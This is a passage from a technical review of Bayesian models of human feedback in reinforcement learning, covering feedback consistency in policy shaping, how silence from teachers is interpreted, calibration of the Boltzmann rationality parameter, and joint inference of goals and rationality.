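Since only the difference between the numbers of "right" and "wrong" labels matters, 102 "right" labels and 100 "wrong" ones are exactly as strong evidence as two "right" labels alone. This is correct if the observer knows C. In practice, a teacher who contradicts themselves that often almost certainly has a C close to one half, so an observer who is unsure of C should treat the mixed record as much weaker evidence than the two "right" labels.

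The even prior is also too high when there are many actions. If exactly one of four actions is optimal, each starts at 25%, and two net "right" labels from a teacher with C = 0.8 raise an action's probability to 84%, compared with 94% under the even prior.

### When only one action is optimal

The formula above judges each action separately. If "left" has two net "right" labels in some Pac-Man position, the other three directions stay at 50%. But if the teacher has a single best action in mind, praise for "left" is also evidence against the rest. Griffith and colleagues therefore use a second version in their experiments:

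P(a is the optimal action) ∝ C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions)

Dividing by (1 − C) raised to the sum of Δ over all the actions gives a shorter form, which Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use:

P(a is the optimal action) ∝ (C / (1 − C))^Δ(a)

This formula has the same form as a Boltzmann rule, with label counts in place of Q-values and log(C/(1 − C)) in place of β, but it describes the observer's beliefs rather than anyone's choices. With C = 0.8, the four directions now have weights of 16, 1, 1 and 1, so "left" has a probability of 84% and each of the others 5%. If "up" then receives one "right" label, its weight rises to 4 and the probability of "left" falls to 73%. Under the first formula, it would have stayed at 94%.

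The second version goes wrong when two actions are equally good. If "left" and "up" are both optimal and both have two net "right" labels, each gets 47%, and neither can rise above 50% if further labels are split equally between them. One reviewer thought the assumption that teachers know only one optimal action was too strong. Griffith and colleagues replied that the assumption extracts more information from each label, because "a yes to one action is a no to other actions". They added that several good actions would still end up rated above the bad ones, only more slowly. That is enough for a program that only needs to choose a good action. An observer who wants to know whether a particular action was a mistake should use the first formula wherever ties are possible.

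### Adding the program's own experience

The program also learns from the game's score. Griffith and colleagues use Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a probability distribution over each Q-value instead of a single estimate. The program repeatedly draws a value for each action from these distributions and counts how often each action has the highest value, to estimate the probability that it is optimal. Advise multiplies these probabilities by those from the labels and rescales the results to add up to one.

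Suppose the program's own experience gives four actions probabilities of 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%, and a teacher with C = 0.8 has given the second action two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones. The weights become 0.5, 4.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so the second action's probability rises to 87%.

Another reviewer complained that multiplying the probabilities gives both sources equal weight even when one is less reliable. Griffith and colleagues answered that the probabilities already reflect each source's reliability, since the labels barely change the result when C is near one half. This works only if neither source is overconfident, but Bayesian Q-learning tends to become certain too soon, so they had to adjust its exploration by hand.

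Multiplication also requires the labels and the program's experience to be independent given whether the action is optimal. Even then, it can count the prior twice. Suppose there are four actions and no evidence, so both sources give an action a 25% chance of being optimal. Multiplying them gives 0.0625 for "optimal" and 0.5625 for "not optimal", which normalizes to a 10% chance that the action is optimal. Erskine and colleagues correct this by dividing by the prior, which restores the 25%. The correction matters when the observer judges whether a single action was optimal, but it changes nothing when the observer compares all four actions and gives them equal priors.

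### Pac-Man and Frogger

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on two small games. Their Pac-Man had a 5×5 grid, two food pellets and one ghost, and their Frogger had a 4×4 grid with two cars and two water hazards. In both, winning added 500 points and dying subtracted 500. They simulated the teacher from a handwritten list of optimal actions, which let them control how often it gave a label and how often the label was correct. They ran each test 500 times, with 300 games per run.

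All three rival methods turn labels into numerical rewards. Action Biasing adds these rewards to the Q-values when the program picks an action, Control Sharing sometimes makes the program take the action with the best labels, and Reward Shaping adds them to the game's own rewards. The teacher labelled every action correctly in the ideal case, and labelled half of them with 80% accuracy in the moderate case. Each score is the gain over the same program without a teacher, as a share of the maximum possible reward.

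| Method | Pac-Man, ideal | Frogger, ideal | Pac-Man, moderate | Frogger, moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Action Biasing | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Control Sharing | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Reward Shaping | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

The ideal case is the stronger evidence for Advise, because the researchers had tuned the other methods for those conditions. In the moderate case they kept those settings but gave Advise the true value of C, and Advise still did worse than two of the other methods in Pac-Man. Griffith and colleagues suggest that Action Biasing gave the labels too much influence, which happened to push the program towards the goal.

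In a larger version of Frogger, with a 6×6 grid, four cars and 33,360 labelled states, Advise still learned faster than the program without a teacher, while the other three methods made almost no difference. Those methods' settings depend on how long a game takes to learn, so they would have needed retuning, whereas Advise's setting, C, depends only on the teacher.

### When C is wrong or unknown

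An observer who sets C too high becomes overconfident. If the true value is 0.55 but the observer assumes 0.8, two "right" labels in a row make the observer 94% confident that an action is optimal, when the correct figure is 60%. The observer expects a bad action to get two "right" labels 4% of the time, but with this teacher it happens 20% of the time. Setting C too low is less dangerous, as long as it stays above one half, because the observer only needs more labels to become confident.

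In the games, however, Griffith and colleagues found that when the true C was 0.8, assuming 0.55 made the teacher almost useless, while assuming 1 made the program learn faster than assuming the true value did. They recommend the closest overestimate, but warn that overestimates can lead to poor play when labels are rare. This may be sensible for a program that can discover its mistakes from the score, but it is bad advice for an observer who wants an accurate probability, because assuming C = 1 makes the observer certain after a single label, even though one label in five is wrong.

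When C is below one half, the labels are wrong more often than right, so the observer should believe the opposite of what the teacher says. Two net "right" labels from a teacher with C = 0.2 leave only a 6% chance that the action was optimal. Such a teacher is as informative as one with C = 0.8, provided the observer knows C. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) confirmed this in simulated Pac-Man games. When the program estimated C, teachers with values of 0.2 and 0.8 helped it about equally. When it assumed that C was 0.8 for every teacher, the unreliable teachers severely harmed its performance.

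The method alternates between estimating C and estimating the probability that the action is optimal. Suppose an action has eight "right" labels and two "wrong" ones, and the observer currently thinks it is 90% likely to be optimal. The expected number of correct labels is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.4 out of ten, so the new estimate of C is 0.74. The observer uses this value to recalculate the probability that the action is optimal, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. In this example, C ends up very close to 0.8. The program does this for each labelled action and averages the results.

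Starting from a different belief can lead to the opposite conclusion. If the observer had initially thought the action only 10% likely to be optimal, the first estimate of C would have been 0.26, and later estimates would have settled near 0.2. The same ten labels fit a good action with a reliable teacher and a bad action with a contrary teacher equally well. The observer can decide between these explanations by using the program's own experience of the game, or by assuming that only one of several actions is optimal, since a contrary teacher would then approve of most of the actions.

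One can also put a prior on C. Erskine and colleagues use one equivalent to having already seen 100 labels from the teacher, 90 of them correct. This prior is so strong that if only 20 of the next 100 labels were correct, the estimate would still be 0.55. In their Pac-Man tests, estimating C worked well for true values from 0.2 to 0.8, whereas fixing it at 0.8 did badly whenever that value was wrong. When the true value was 0.8, fixing C there gave the best result, so estimating C did less well than knowing it.

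### Human teachers

*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015), published two years after Advise, replaced the simulated teacher with 26 volunteers, who watched videos of Pac-Man games and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. A simulated teacher labelled the same videos, using a strategy that always won. The researchers set C to 0.7 for everybody and measured the program's average score over 1,000 games of learning.

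On one board, the program scored 426 without a teacher, 444 with the simulated teacher and 462 with the volunteers. On the other, the scores were 354, 372 and 413. The researchers had expected people to do worse than the simulation. They think people did better because they recognised many ways of winning, while the simulated teacher called any departure from its own strategy a mistake. (It also gave no label in situations it had never met, which may account for some of the gap.)

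A "wrong" label can mean that the move was bad or only that the labeller would have chosen a different one. An observer who confuses the two will judge good moves to be mistakes. The volunteers' labels suit the first formula, which Cederborg and colleagues used and which allows several actions to be optimal.

### What silence means

The volunteers said nothing about 30% of the actions. Advise ignores silence, but a teacher who praises good actions and never comments on bad ones is giving information by staying quiet. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, model this with three numbers. The teacher misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent about an action they judge correct with probability μ₊, and stays silent about one they judge incorrect with probability μ₋. This gives:

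P(silence | correct action) = (1 − ε) × μ₊ + ε × μ₋

P(silence | incorrect action) = ε × μ₊ + (1 − ε) × μ₋

An explicit label has the same effect as in Advise, with C = 1 − ε. The effect of silence depends on the teacher's habits. Suppose a teacher with ε = 0.05 ignores 10% of the actions they think correct (μ₊ = 0.1) and 90% of those they think incorrect (μ₋ = 0.9). The probability of silence is then 14% after a correct action and 86% after an incorrect one. If the action was equally likely to be correct or incorrect beforehand, silence lowers its chance of being correct to 14%, the same effect as a "wrong" label from a teacher with C = 0.86. If the two rates are swapped, so that the teacher mostly comments on mistakes, silence raises that chance to 86%. If μ₊ and μ₋ are equal, silence gives no information about whether the action is correct.

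Loftin and colleagues asked people to train an animated dog to run towards approaching rats. In 227 sessions with volunteers, many of them recruited from dog-training groups, the teachers mainly praised correct actions in 125, commented on both correct actions and mistakes in 93 (41%), mainly punished mistakes in 6, and rarely commented in 3. Paid online workers commented on both in about 86% of sessions. An observer therefore can't safely assume that silence means the same thing from one group of teachers as from another.

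The second algorithm, I-SABL, learns the teacher's habits during training. Once explicit labels have shown which action is correct in some situations, it can check how often the teacher was silent there after correct and incorrect actions. In a study with 43 people, the dog learned the task perfectly in 50% of sessions with I-SABL, compared with 23% for a version that ignored silence. In a simulation with a teacher who mainly praised, I-SABL needed about 69 steps to identify the goal, and the version that ignored silence needed 153. A version that wrongly treated silence as approval usually never identified it.

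The researchers set I-SABL's ε in advance rather than having the algorithm learn it. They measured it afterwards from the explicit labels, and found error rates of 8.5% among the volunteers and 3.4% in one group of online workers. These correspond to values of C of about 0.92 and 0.97. Cederborg and colleagues assumed a value of only 0.7, but judging a move in Pac-Man is harder than seeing which side a rat is coming from.

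Cederborg and colleagues found that reading silence as "good" helped their program, even when they had told the teachers that it would count as "bad". Much of the benefit may have come from the player's skill, because the videos showed fairly competent play and the program also did better when the researchers marked every action in them "good" than when they marked every action "bad". The result may therefore be compatible with the dog trainers' habits, although the two seem to conflict. An observer should put the player's general competence into the prior and use silence only for the information it adds.

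### Situations that never repeat

Counting labels works only if the same state comes up again. A robot arm is almost never in exactly the same position twice, so most actions would have one label or none. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz (2021), in *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces (Student Abstract)*, train a neural network to estimate the probability y that an action is optimal, including in positions without labels. For a "right" label, the network's training penalty is

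−log[y × C + (1 − y) × (1 − C)]

and for a "wrong" label, y and 1 − y change places. If C is 1, a label that contradicts a confident prediction brings an almost unlimited penalty. If C is 0.75, the penalty can't exceed 1.39, so a single false label has less power to distort the network.

In a simulated arm-reaching task, this method improved learning by 16% over a program without a teacher when all the labels were correct. When 75% were correct, the gain was 4%, and at 60% the program did 2% worse, though both differences were small enough to be due to chance. The researchers supplied the true C each time and left testing the effect of a wrong value to later work.

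More recent projects use labels to guide programs towards good actions in practical tasks. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) uses them to guide sequences of changes to software models. Erskine and colleagues applied their extension of Advise to insulin doses for simulated diabetes patients. Their program requests labels for the actions whose optimality is most uncertain, and combines the answers of several simulated teachers of differing reliability. During training, a virtual adult's blood sugar stayed in the healthy range 61% of the time without labels, 80% with labels on randomly chosen actions and 89% with labels on the most uncertain ones. For a virtual child, the figures were 37%, 50% and 54%. In simpler games with many good routes, labelling the most uncertain actions was little or no better than labelling random ones, perhaps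 because the uncertainty was often between equally good actions.

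## Measuring a person's rationality level when the goal is known

The rationality level β describes people who choose among options, much as the feedback consistency C describes people who judge actions as right or wrong. An observer who knows what each option is worth to a person can estimate β from that person's choices. Observers usually do this by calibration. They give the person a goal, such as scoring points under a stated rule, record the person's choices, and find the β that makes those choices most probable.

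### Twenty comparisons

Suppose someone makes 20 comparisons, each between two options whose values differ by one point, and picks the better option 16 times. Under the Boltzmann model, the chance of picking it is 1/(1 + exp(−β)). The whole record is most probable when this chance equals the observed 80%, which gives

β = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

An estimate of rationality from twenty choices is imprecise. The standard error is 1/√(20 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 0.56, so a rough 95% interval runs from 0.3 to 2.5. A person at the bottom of that range picks the better option 57% of the time, and a person at the top picks it 92% of the time. Halving the width of the interval would take 80 comparisons.

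The standard error also depends on how difficult the comparisons are. If the options differed by only 0.1 points, this person would be close to guessing, and 20 comparisons would give a standard error of 4.5. If they differed by 5 points, the person would make a mistake about once in a thousand choices, and the standard error would be 1.4. The standard error is smallest when the gap is about 1.7 points, where the person chooses correctly 92% of the time.

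If the person gets all 20 choices right, a higher β always fits better, so the estimate is infinite. The data still set a rough minimum, because anyone with a β below 1.8 would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. The observer needs a prior to get a finite estimate. A uniform prior on the chance of picking the better option works like adding one correct choice and one mistake to the record. The most probable β after a perfect score is then ln 21, or about 3.0, and the estimate for 16 out of 20 falls from 1.39 to 1.22.

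The same method works for choices among any number of options. Ghosal and colleagues choose the β that maximises

β × r(chosen option) − log Σ exp(β × r(option))

where r is the known reward and the sum runs over the choice set. With several choices, the observer adds up one such expression for each. At the maximum, the total reward that the Boltzmann model predicts equals the total the person actually earned. The estimate therefore ignores which mistakes the person made. Among options worth 10, 9 and 0, for example, someone who makes a few gross mistakes can get the same β as someone who often settles for the 9.

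*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that β is not identifiable without a known reward function, because β depends on the scale of the rewards.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes an alternative measure that stays finite after a perfect score. For a known utility function, it takes the most random policy at each achievable level of performance, finds the one that best predicts the behaviour, and measures how much better that policy predicts it than random choice does. The person with 16 correct choices scores 0.28 bits per comparison, and a perfect record scores 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two options. Someone who got only 4 right would also score 0.28, because picking the worse option that often is as unlikely to happen by chance as picking the better one that often. The measure therefore shows how strongly a goal shapes behaviour, but an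 observer has to check separately whether the person is pursuing the goal or avoiding it.

### Testing calibration on simulated people

Researchers had usually set β to 1 or another fixed value, whatever kind of feedback they collected. Ghosal and colleagues tested whether measuring it was worth the trouble. They applied the Boltzmann rule to three kinds of feedback. The likelihood of a demonstration is the product of the probabilities of its steps, calculated from soft Q-values. A comparison is a choice between the total rewards of two trajectories. For a stop command, the options are the possible stopping times:

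P(stop at time t) = exp(β × reward up to t) / Σ exp(β × reward up to k), summed over every possible stopping time k

Suppose a robot's planned path has running totals of 0, 1, 2 and −1 at its four possible stopping points. With β = 1, a person has a 64% chance of stopping the robot where the total is 2, a 24% chance where it is 1, a 9% chance where it is 0, and a 3% chance of letting it run to the end.

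The tests used a 10×10 grid with tiles in four colours, and the reward function gave each colour a value. A simulated person gave five responses for each of four known goals, and the algorithm fitted β to these 20 responses. The person then gave five responses for a new goal, which the algorithm had to infer. The researchers measured regret, which is 0 if planning with the inferred rewards works as well as planning with the true ones, and 1 if it works no better than acting at random. They compared regret using the fitted β, a default β of 1, and the true β (the oracle).

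For all three kinds of feedback, the fitted β did about as well as the oracle. The default did much worse when the simulated person was very noisy, but about as well when they were more rational than the default implied. The fitted β was off by 0.05 to 0.06 on average, far below the standard error of 0.56 in the 20-comparison example. This is probably because whole paths can differ by many points, which makes them more informative about a low β.

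These simulated people were Boltzmann-rational. In a harder test, Ghosal and colleagues checked whether a fitted β still helped when the simulated people had systematic biases. They simulated myopia, extremal bias (judging a path by its most intense moment) and optimism, using the modified Bellman updates of Chan and colleagues. Each person made Boltzmann choices with β = 1, but based on distorted values. The oracle was now given the exact bias.

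With demonstrations, fitting β reduced regret for myopia and extremal bias, but regret often stayed above the oracle's. For a person with both biases, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with the oracle. Fitting made no difference for optimism, and regret grew as the optimism became stronger. For myopic people, fitting also helped with comparisons but made little difference with stop commands.

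Part of the explanation is that the best β varied more from goal to goal for some biases than for others. It was nearly constant for a myopic person, so a value measured on one goal also suited the next, but it varied widely for an optimist. An optimist may choose well when outcomes are certain and badly when there is a tempting gamble, so the measured β depends on how many gambles the calibration goals include. At the strongest settings of optimism, no combination of reward function and Boltzmann model came close to matching the person's behaviour.

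Even when β is stable and the model fits well, an observer should check whether other goals explain the behaviour about as well as the favoured one. When the person was extremely myopic, with a discount factor of 0.1, the Boltzmann model fitted well and β barely changed between goals, yet the algorithm did worse than the oracle. Nearly all the candidate reward functions fitted the behaviour equally well, so it was impossible to tell from the data which was right.

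### Why overestimating β does more harm

Fitting helped most when it corrected a β that was too high. Here is an example of the danger of a high β. A person faces 20 choices between two options. Under their true goal, one option is better by 1 point in the first nineteen choices and by 5 points in the last. They choose the better option every time except the last. Before seeing the choices, the observer thinks it equally likely that the person has this goal or that they don't care about any of the options and pick at random. The β that best fits the choices under the true goal is about 1.

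| β the observer assumes | Probability of the true goal |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 66% |
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 0.001% |

An observer who assumes a rationality level β three times too high reaches the wrong answer, because at β = 5 a single 5-point mistake is so improbable that it outweighs nineteen correct choices as evidence. Assuming a β ten times too low only makes the observer less sure of the right answer.

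Ghosal and colleagues give three propositions to explain this asymmetry. One bounds the damage from a mistake. If the person's choice is worse than the best option by some loss, then

P(choice | true reward function) ≤ exp(−β × loss)

For a loss of 2 points, the limit is 14% at β = 1 and 0.005% at β = 5. The limit falls exponentially as the assumed β rises, which makes the true goal harder to believe.

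In another proposition, Ghosal and colleagues conclude that a higher β makes the observer more confident. At β = 0, the observer keeps the prior. As β approaches infinity, the observer rules out every reward function under which the choice was not the best available. The proof compares only these two extremes, so it does not show that confidence rises steadily between them.

The remaining proposition is that when the person is optimal, the true reward function is a maximum-likelihood estimate, whatever β the observer assumes. It is meant to show that a low β is safe in that case, but it is not true in general. If a person picks an option worth 1 to them over an option worth 0, a reward function that values the first option at 10 makes their choice more probable than the true one does. However, at any β, an optimal choice is at least as probable under the true reward function as it would be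 if the person picked at random.

The simulations support the advice to choose a low β when in doubt. With myopic demonstrators, lowering the default β from 1 to 0.5 brought the results closer to those of the fitted β, and raising it to 5 made them worse. Griffith and colleagues recommended choosing a high C when in doubt, but in their case the game's score could reveal the program's mistakes.

An underestimate is only safe for some purposes. When Ghosal and colleagues measured the error in the inferred rewards themselves instead of regret, assuming too low a β did increase it. A robot can choose a good path without knowing exactly how much the person prefers blue tiles to red ones, but an observer who wants to know the strength of that preference needs an accurate β. (With unlimited data a wrong β can be harmless, but these algorithms had five responses.)

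### Which feedback to ask for

If the observer can choose what to ask the person, β also affects which question is best. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) notes that at infinite β, a demonstration shows that the person prefers no other path to the one demonstrated. When β is low, however, the large number of possible paths becomes a disadvantage of demonstrations.

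Suppose a street has twenty doors, four of which lead to cafés. A person wants to visit one particular café, which is worth 1 point to them, and every other door is worth nothing. The observer considers the four cafés equally likely to be the right one, so they need 2 bits of information to identify it. In a demonstration, the person goes through one of the twenty doors. In a comparison, they choose between two of the cafés.

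| β | Expected information from a demonstration | From a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.009 bits | 0.022 bits |
| 5 | 1.65 bits | 0.47 bits |

At β = 0.5, the person goes through a door that isn't a café 77% of the time, and the observer learns nothing from this. The comparison excludes those doors. At β = 5, the person usually walks straight to the right café, but half of all comparisons leave that café out, so the answers to them are random.

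Ghosal and colleagues found the same reversal on their grid and analysed it in a simplified problem with similar features. The advantage of comparisons depends on the observer knowing roughly what to ask about. When there are many possible goals, the person is indifferent between the options in most comparisons, so demonstrations may be better even for a person whose choices are noisy.

People may also be more careful with one kind of feedback than another. Ghosal and colleagues simulated an algorithm that always requested the kind of feedback it calculated would be most informative. In one test, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stop commands and 10 for comparisons, and the default was 1 for all of them. The correct values mattered most for choosing the questions, because they led the algorithm to request comparisons. Using the default to interpret the answers did less harm, since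 it underestimated β for comparisons. In another test, the default was 10 and the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stop commands. The algorithm mostly requested demonstrations even with the wrong values, but then treated them as far more reliable than they were, so the correct β mattered more for interpreting the answers.

These results are evidence against the common practice of starting with demonstrations and refining the result with comparisons, because the best order depends on the person and the interface. The calculation leaves out the time and effort that each kind of feedback takes. A slightly less informative comparison may still be the better request if the person can answer it in a few seconds.

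Ghosal and colleagues then tried the method on seven people aged 21 to 58. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, which were shown on screen as points per colour. To make the demonstrations difficult, the researchers had the marker move six times a second and keep sliding in its last direction unless the person pressed a key. For the comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see how long each path spent on each colour.

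The algorithm inferred each reward function using a β fitted to the same person's responses for the other four. This worked better than the default for demonstrations (p = 0.02), and the benefit was particularly large when the algorithm could choose between the two kinds of feedback (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons, where people were close to optimal. The test probably treated the 35 results from seven people as independent, which would make the evidence weaker than the p-values indicate. The study also favoured calibration, because the researchers had designed one kind of feedback to be much harder than the other.

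### Does β carry over?

In the user study, the goal changed but the grid and the controls stayed the same. Carrying β over to a different task is much less reliable. In *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context* (Eckstein, Master and colleagues, 2022), 291 people aged 8 to 30 did three learning tasks in one session. In one task, they learned which of two flowers each butterfly preferred. In another, they looked for a coin in one of two boxes, and the correct box changed without warning. Decision noise, measured as 1/β, averaged 0.095 in the butterfly task and 0.33 in the box task, or β values of about 10.5 and 3.

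These averages differed more between the tasks than individuals did within each task. People who were noisier with the butterflies tended to be noisier with the boxes, but only weakly (the coefficient was 0.28 after adjusting for age). The lower β for the boxes may not reflect worse decisions, because trying the other box is sensible when the coin might have moved.

Pike, Board and colleagues (2026), in *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, found similarly weak correlations among 548 adults who did five tasks. For the parameters that play the role of β, the strongest correlation between two tasks was 0.23. It rose to 0.35 when they estimated both tasks in a single model to allow for measurement error. Even then, β in one task explains only about 12% of the variation in the other. Most parameters were fairly stable when 115 of the participants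 repeated the tasks two weeks later, so unreliable measurement alone does not explain the weak correlations.

In most of these experiments, people had to learn the options' values by trial and error. The researchers estimated β together with the way people learned, so a mistaken model of learning could have distorted the estimate of β. Chess endgames avoid this problem because computers have worked out the result of perfect play for every position with up to six pieces. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) analysed 24.6 million decisions in such positions by amateurs and 880,000 by top players. It counted a move as a blunder if the move gave up a win or draw that the player could have forced.

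A simple model fitted the overall pattern well. If a position has n legal moves, of which b are blunders, and the player is c times as likely to choose any given good move as any given blunder, then

P(blunder) = b / [c × (n − b) + b]

The best value of c was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the top players. If every blunder lowers the reward by one unit, the model is a Boltzmann model with β = ln c, or about 2.7 and 4.6 respectively.

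The position mattered more than the player. According to the formula, amateurs blunder 38% of the time when 90% of the legal moves are blunders, but only 3% of the time when 30% are. Top players blunder 8% of the time in the more dangerous positions, which is more often than amateurs do in the safer ones. Anderson and colleagues saw the same reversal in the actual games. An observer who compares people by how often they make mistakes can therefore be measuring the difficulty of the situations they faced. β corrects for the number of bad options, but not for everything that makes a position hard. In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones, which a model with a single β per player can't explain.

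One response is to estimate rationality separately for each situation. *Quantifying Human Rationality in Ad-hoc Teamwork* (Hanina, Mirsky and colleagues, 2022) does this to help robots cooperate with people they have never met. In the study, 45 people each played 16 rounds of a grid game in which they walked to a workstation and an artificial partner had to work out which tool to bring. For each square, the researchers calculated R, the share of visits on which people took a step along a shortest route to their goal. R was close to 1 on about 60% of the 399 squares people visited and below 0.1 on about 10%. Most of the squares below 0.1 had only one visit in total.

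They convert R into a rationality level λ, their name for β, with the rule

λ ∝ 1/|log(R + ε)| − 1/|log ε|, where ε = 0.00001

This is a rough index rather than a fitted Boltzmann parameter, because it ignores the number of available actions and how bad the mistakes are. Someone who picks at random among four directions, only one of them optimal, has R = 0.25 and gets a value of 0.63 before scaling, although the correct β is 0. A single optimal step on an otherwise unvisited square gives about 100,000. A prior would prevent such extremes. The method also sets R to 0 both for squares with no data and for squares where people always went wrong, and a prior would distinguish the two. The results combine all 45 people, so they show where people tend to make mistakes but not who makes them.

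Even within one task, a person may plan well but carry out the plan clumsily. In the study by Ghosal and colleagues, the sliding marker could make a good plan look poor, so a single β fitted to those demonstrations depends on the controls as well as the person. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) uses one Boltzmann model for choosing a plan and another for carrying it out, each with its own β.

Researchers differ in how far they allow for such variation. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) generally assumes that demonstrations are optimal, which amounts to an infinite β. This is the riskiest assumption if people make mistakes. *MAVRL* (2026) gives its simulated demonstrations and comparisons separate β values. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies β for each judgement according to its expected reliability. *RLHF-Blender* (2023) suggests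 using measured β values as priors for later estimates. Such a prior should probably be broad, because the correlations between tasks are weak.

### When the behaviour does not fit the goal

An observer can also update its estimate of β while watching. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) did this for a small drone sharing a room with a person walking to a known spot. The drone keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and revises these probabilities with Bayes' rule after every step.

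Suppose the spot is 10 metres away and the person takes a one-metre step. The whole walk is 10 metres long if they step straight towards the spot and 11.05 metres if they step sideways. The straight step is about 36,000 times as probable as the sideways one if β is 10 per metre, but only 1.1 times as probable if β is 0.1. One sideways step is therefore enough to make the drone treat the high value as very unlikely. It then predicts a wider range of movements and keeps further away from the person.

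In one of the examples, the person steps aside to avoid spilled coffee that the drone doesn't know about. Her estimated β falls even though her detour is sensible. Fisac and colleagues therefore call β "model confidence" rather than rationality. They also let the drone's beliefs drift back towards equal probabilities between observations, so that old steps count for less and β can recover once she has passed the spill. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) lets the goal change over time as well. Calibration calls for the same caution, because a low β means that the assumed goal and model predict the behaviour badly, and carelessness is only one possible reason.

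Sometimes the observer has only a list of possible goals. Behaviour can still look irrational if it is inefficient for all of them. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, measure this as

rationality measure = the maximum, over the possible goals, of (cost of the best plan) / (cost of the best plan that includes the observed actions)

For example, a walker may be going to a café or a library. The shortest route to the café takes 10 minutes, but given the path so far, the whole trip will take at least 12.5 minutes, a ratio of 0.8. The shortest route to the library takes 12 minutes, but the whole trip will take at least 20, a ratio of 0.6. The rationality measure is 0.8 because the observer judges the walker by the most favourable goal.

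Masters and Sardina wanted this measure because Ramirez and Geffner's established method of goal recognition handles erratic behaviour badly. It scores each goal by 1/(1 + exp(β × extra cost)), where the extra cost is how much the observed actions add to the cost of reaching that goal, and then rescales the scores to add up to one. With β = 1 and extra costs of 0 for the café and 2 for the library, the café gets 81%. If the person then wanders pointlessly, adding 10 to both extra costs, the café's probability rises to 88%. The 1 in the denominator lowers the café's probability when the extra costs are low but has almost no effect when they are high. Masters and Sardina proved that this rise happens whenever the extra cost increases equally for every goal, so the method favours the likeliest goal more strongly as the person's behaviour becomes less rational.

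Their solution drops the 1, so each goal's score is exp(−β × extra cost), and sets β to the rationality measure raised to a chosen power. In one example with three possible goals, a person walks in a loop and passes the same point repeatedly. With a power of 2, the leading goal's probability at that point is 98% on the first visit, 58% on the second and 34% by the tenth, when all three goals are about equally likely. Under the older formula with β = 0.1, it rises from 42% to 48%.

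The measure has two weaknesses. Someone walking efficiently to a place that isn't on the list will look irrational. Also, the measure is a ratio without units, but the formula multiplies it by a cost that has units. Switching from minutes to seconds would make the observer 60 times as sensitive to the same delay, so the rule still needs a calibrated scale.

People seem to judge someone's movements by how that person usually moves. Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger (2020), in *Beyond rationality*, tested this against the possibility that observers compare movements with the most efficient path. In their first experiment, people quickly learned an agent's idiosyncratic movements and discounted them when working out what the agent was trying to do. In the second, people described what they saw in their own words. Whether they explained an unnecessary movement by a goal depended on how efficient it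 was for that agent, not on how efficient the path was objectively. For example, a detour more strongly suggests a goal if the person usually walks straight than if they usually weave about.

A single β can't capture habitual weaving, because it treats the weaving as random error. A habitual movement is closer to the default distribution in Ortega and Braun's model, and the observer would have to learn that distribution for each person. Infants may not make this adjustment. Liu and Spelke (2016) found that six-month-olds expected agents to take the most efficient path to their goal, even if those agents had previously moved inefficiently.

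## Inferring the goal and the rationality level together

Calibration gives the observer a person's β when the goal is known. An observer who knows neither the goal nor β can treat both as unknown and revise beliefs about them together. For a trajectory of states s and actions a, Bayes' rule gives

P(r, β | trajectory) ∝ P(r) × P(β) × Π [exp(β Q_r(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q_r(s, a′))]

Here Q_r(s, a) is the Q-value under the reward function r, the product Π runs over the steps of the trajectory, and the sum runs over the actions available at each step. Writing the prior as P(r) × P(β) assumes that the person's goal and carefulness are unrelated. Multiplying over steps assumes that each action is independent of the others once the Q-values are fixed, which Bajgar and colleagues assume explicitly.

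### Computing the posterior

As a small example, the commuter from the railway station loses one point for each minute of walking, but the observer no longer knows how many points, w, she loses for each minute beside traffic. Over ten evenings she turns into the park eight times. On seven of those eight evenings she goes straight on at the fork, and on the other she takes the loop around the pond. The observer considers three values of w and three of β, and gives all nine combinations the same prior probability.

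The observer first computes the Q-values, which are −8 − 6w for the main road and −12 for the park. The park is therefore better by 6w − 4 points, which is −4, 2 or 8 depending on w. At the fork, going straight on is better by 5 points whatever w is. These are ordinary Q-values, which don't depend on β, so the observer solves the planning problem once for each reward function. With soft or self-consistent values, the observer would have to solve it once for each combination of reward function and β.

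Next comes the likelihood of the 18 choices. If w = 1 and β = 0.4, the commuter turns into the park with probability 0.69 and goes straight on with probability 0.88, so the likelihood is

0.69⁸ × 0.31² × 0.88⁷ × 0.12 ≈ 0.00024

Dividing each of the nine likelihoods by their total gives the posterior.

| | β = 0.1 | β = 0.4 | β = 1 | Any β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.8% |
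| w = 1 | 5.5% | 57.2% | 7.8% | 70.4% |
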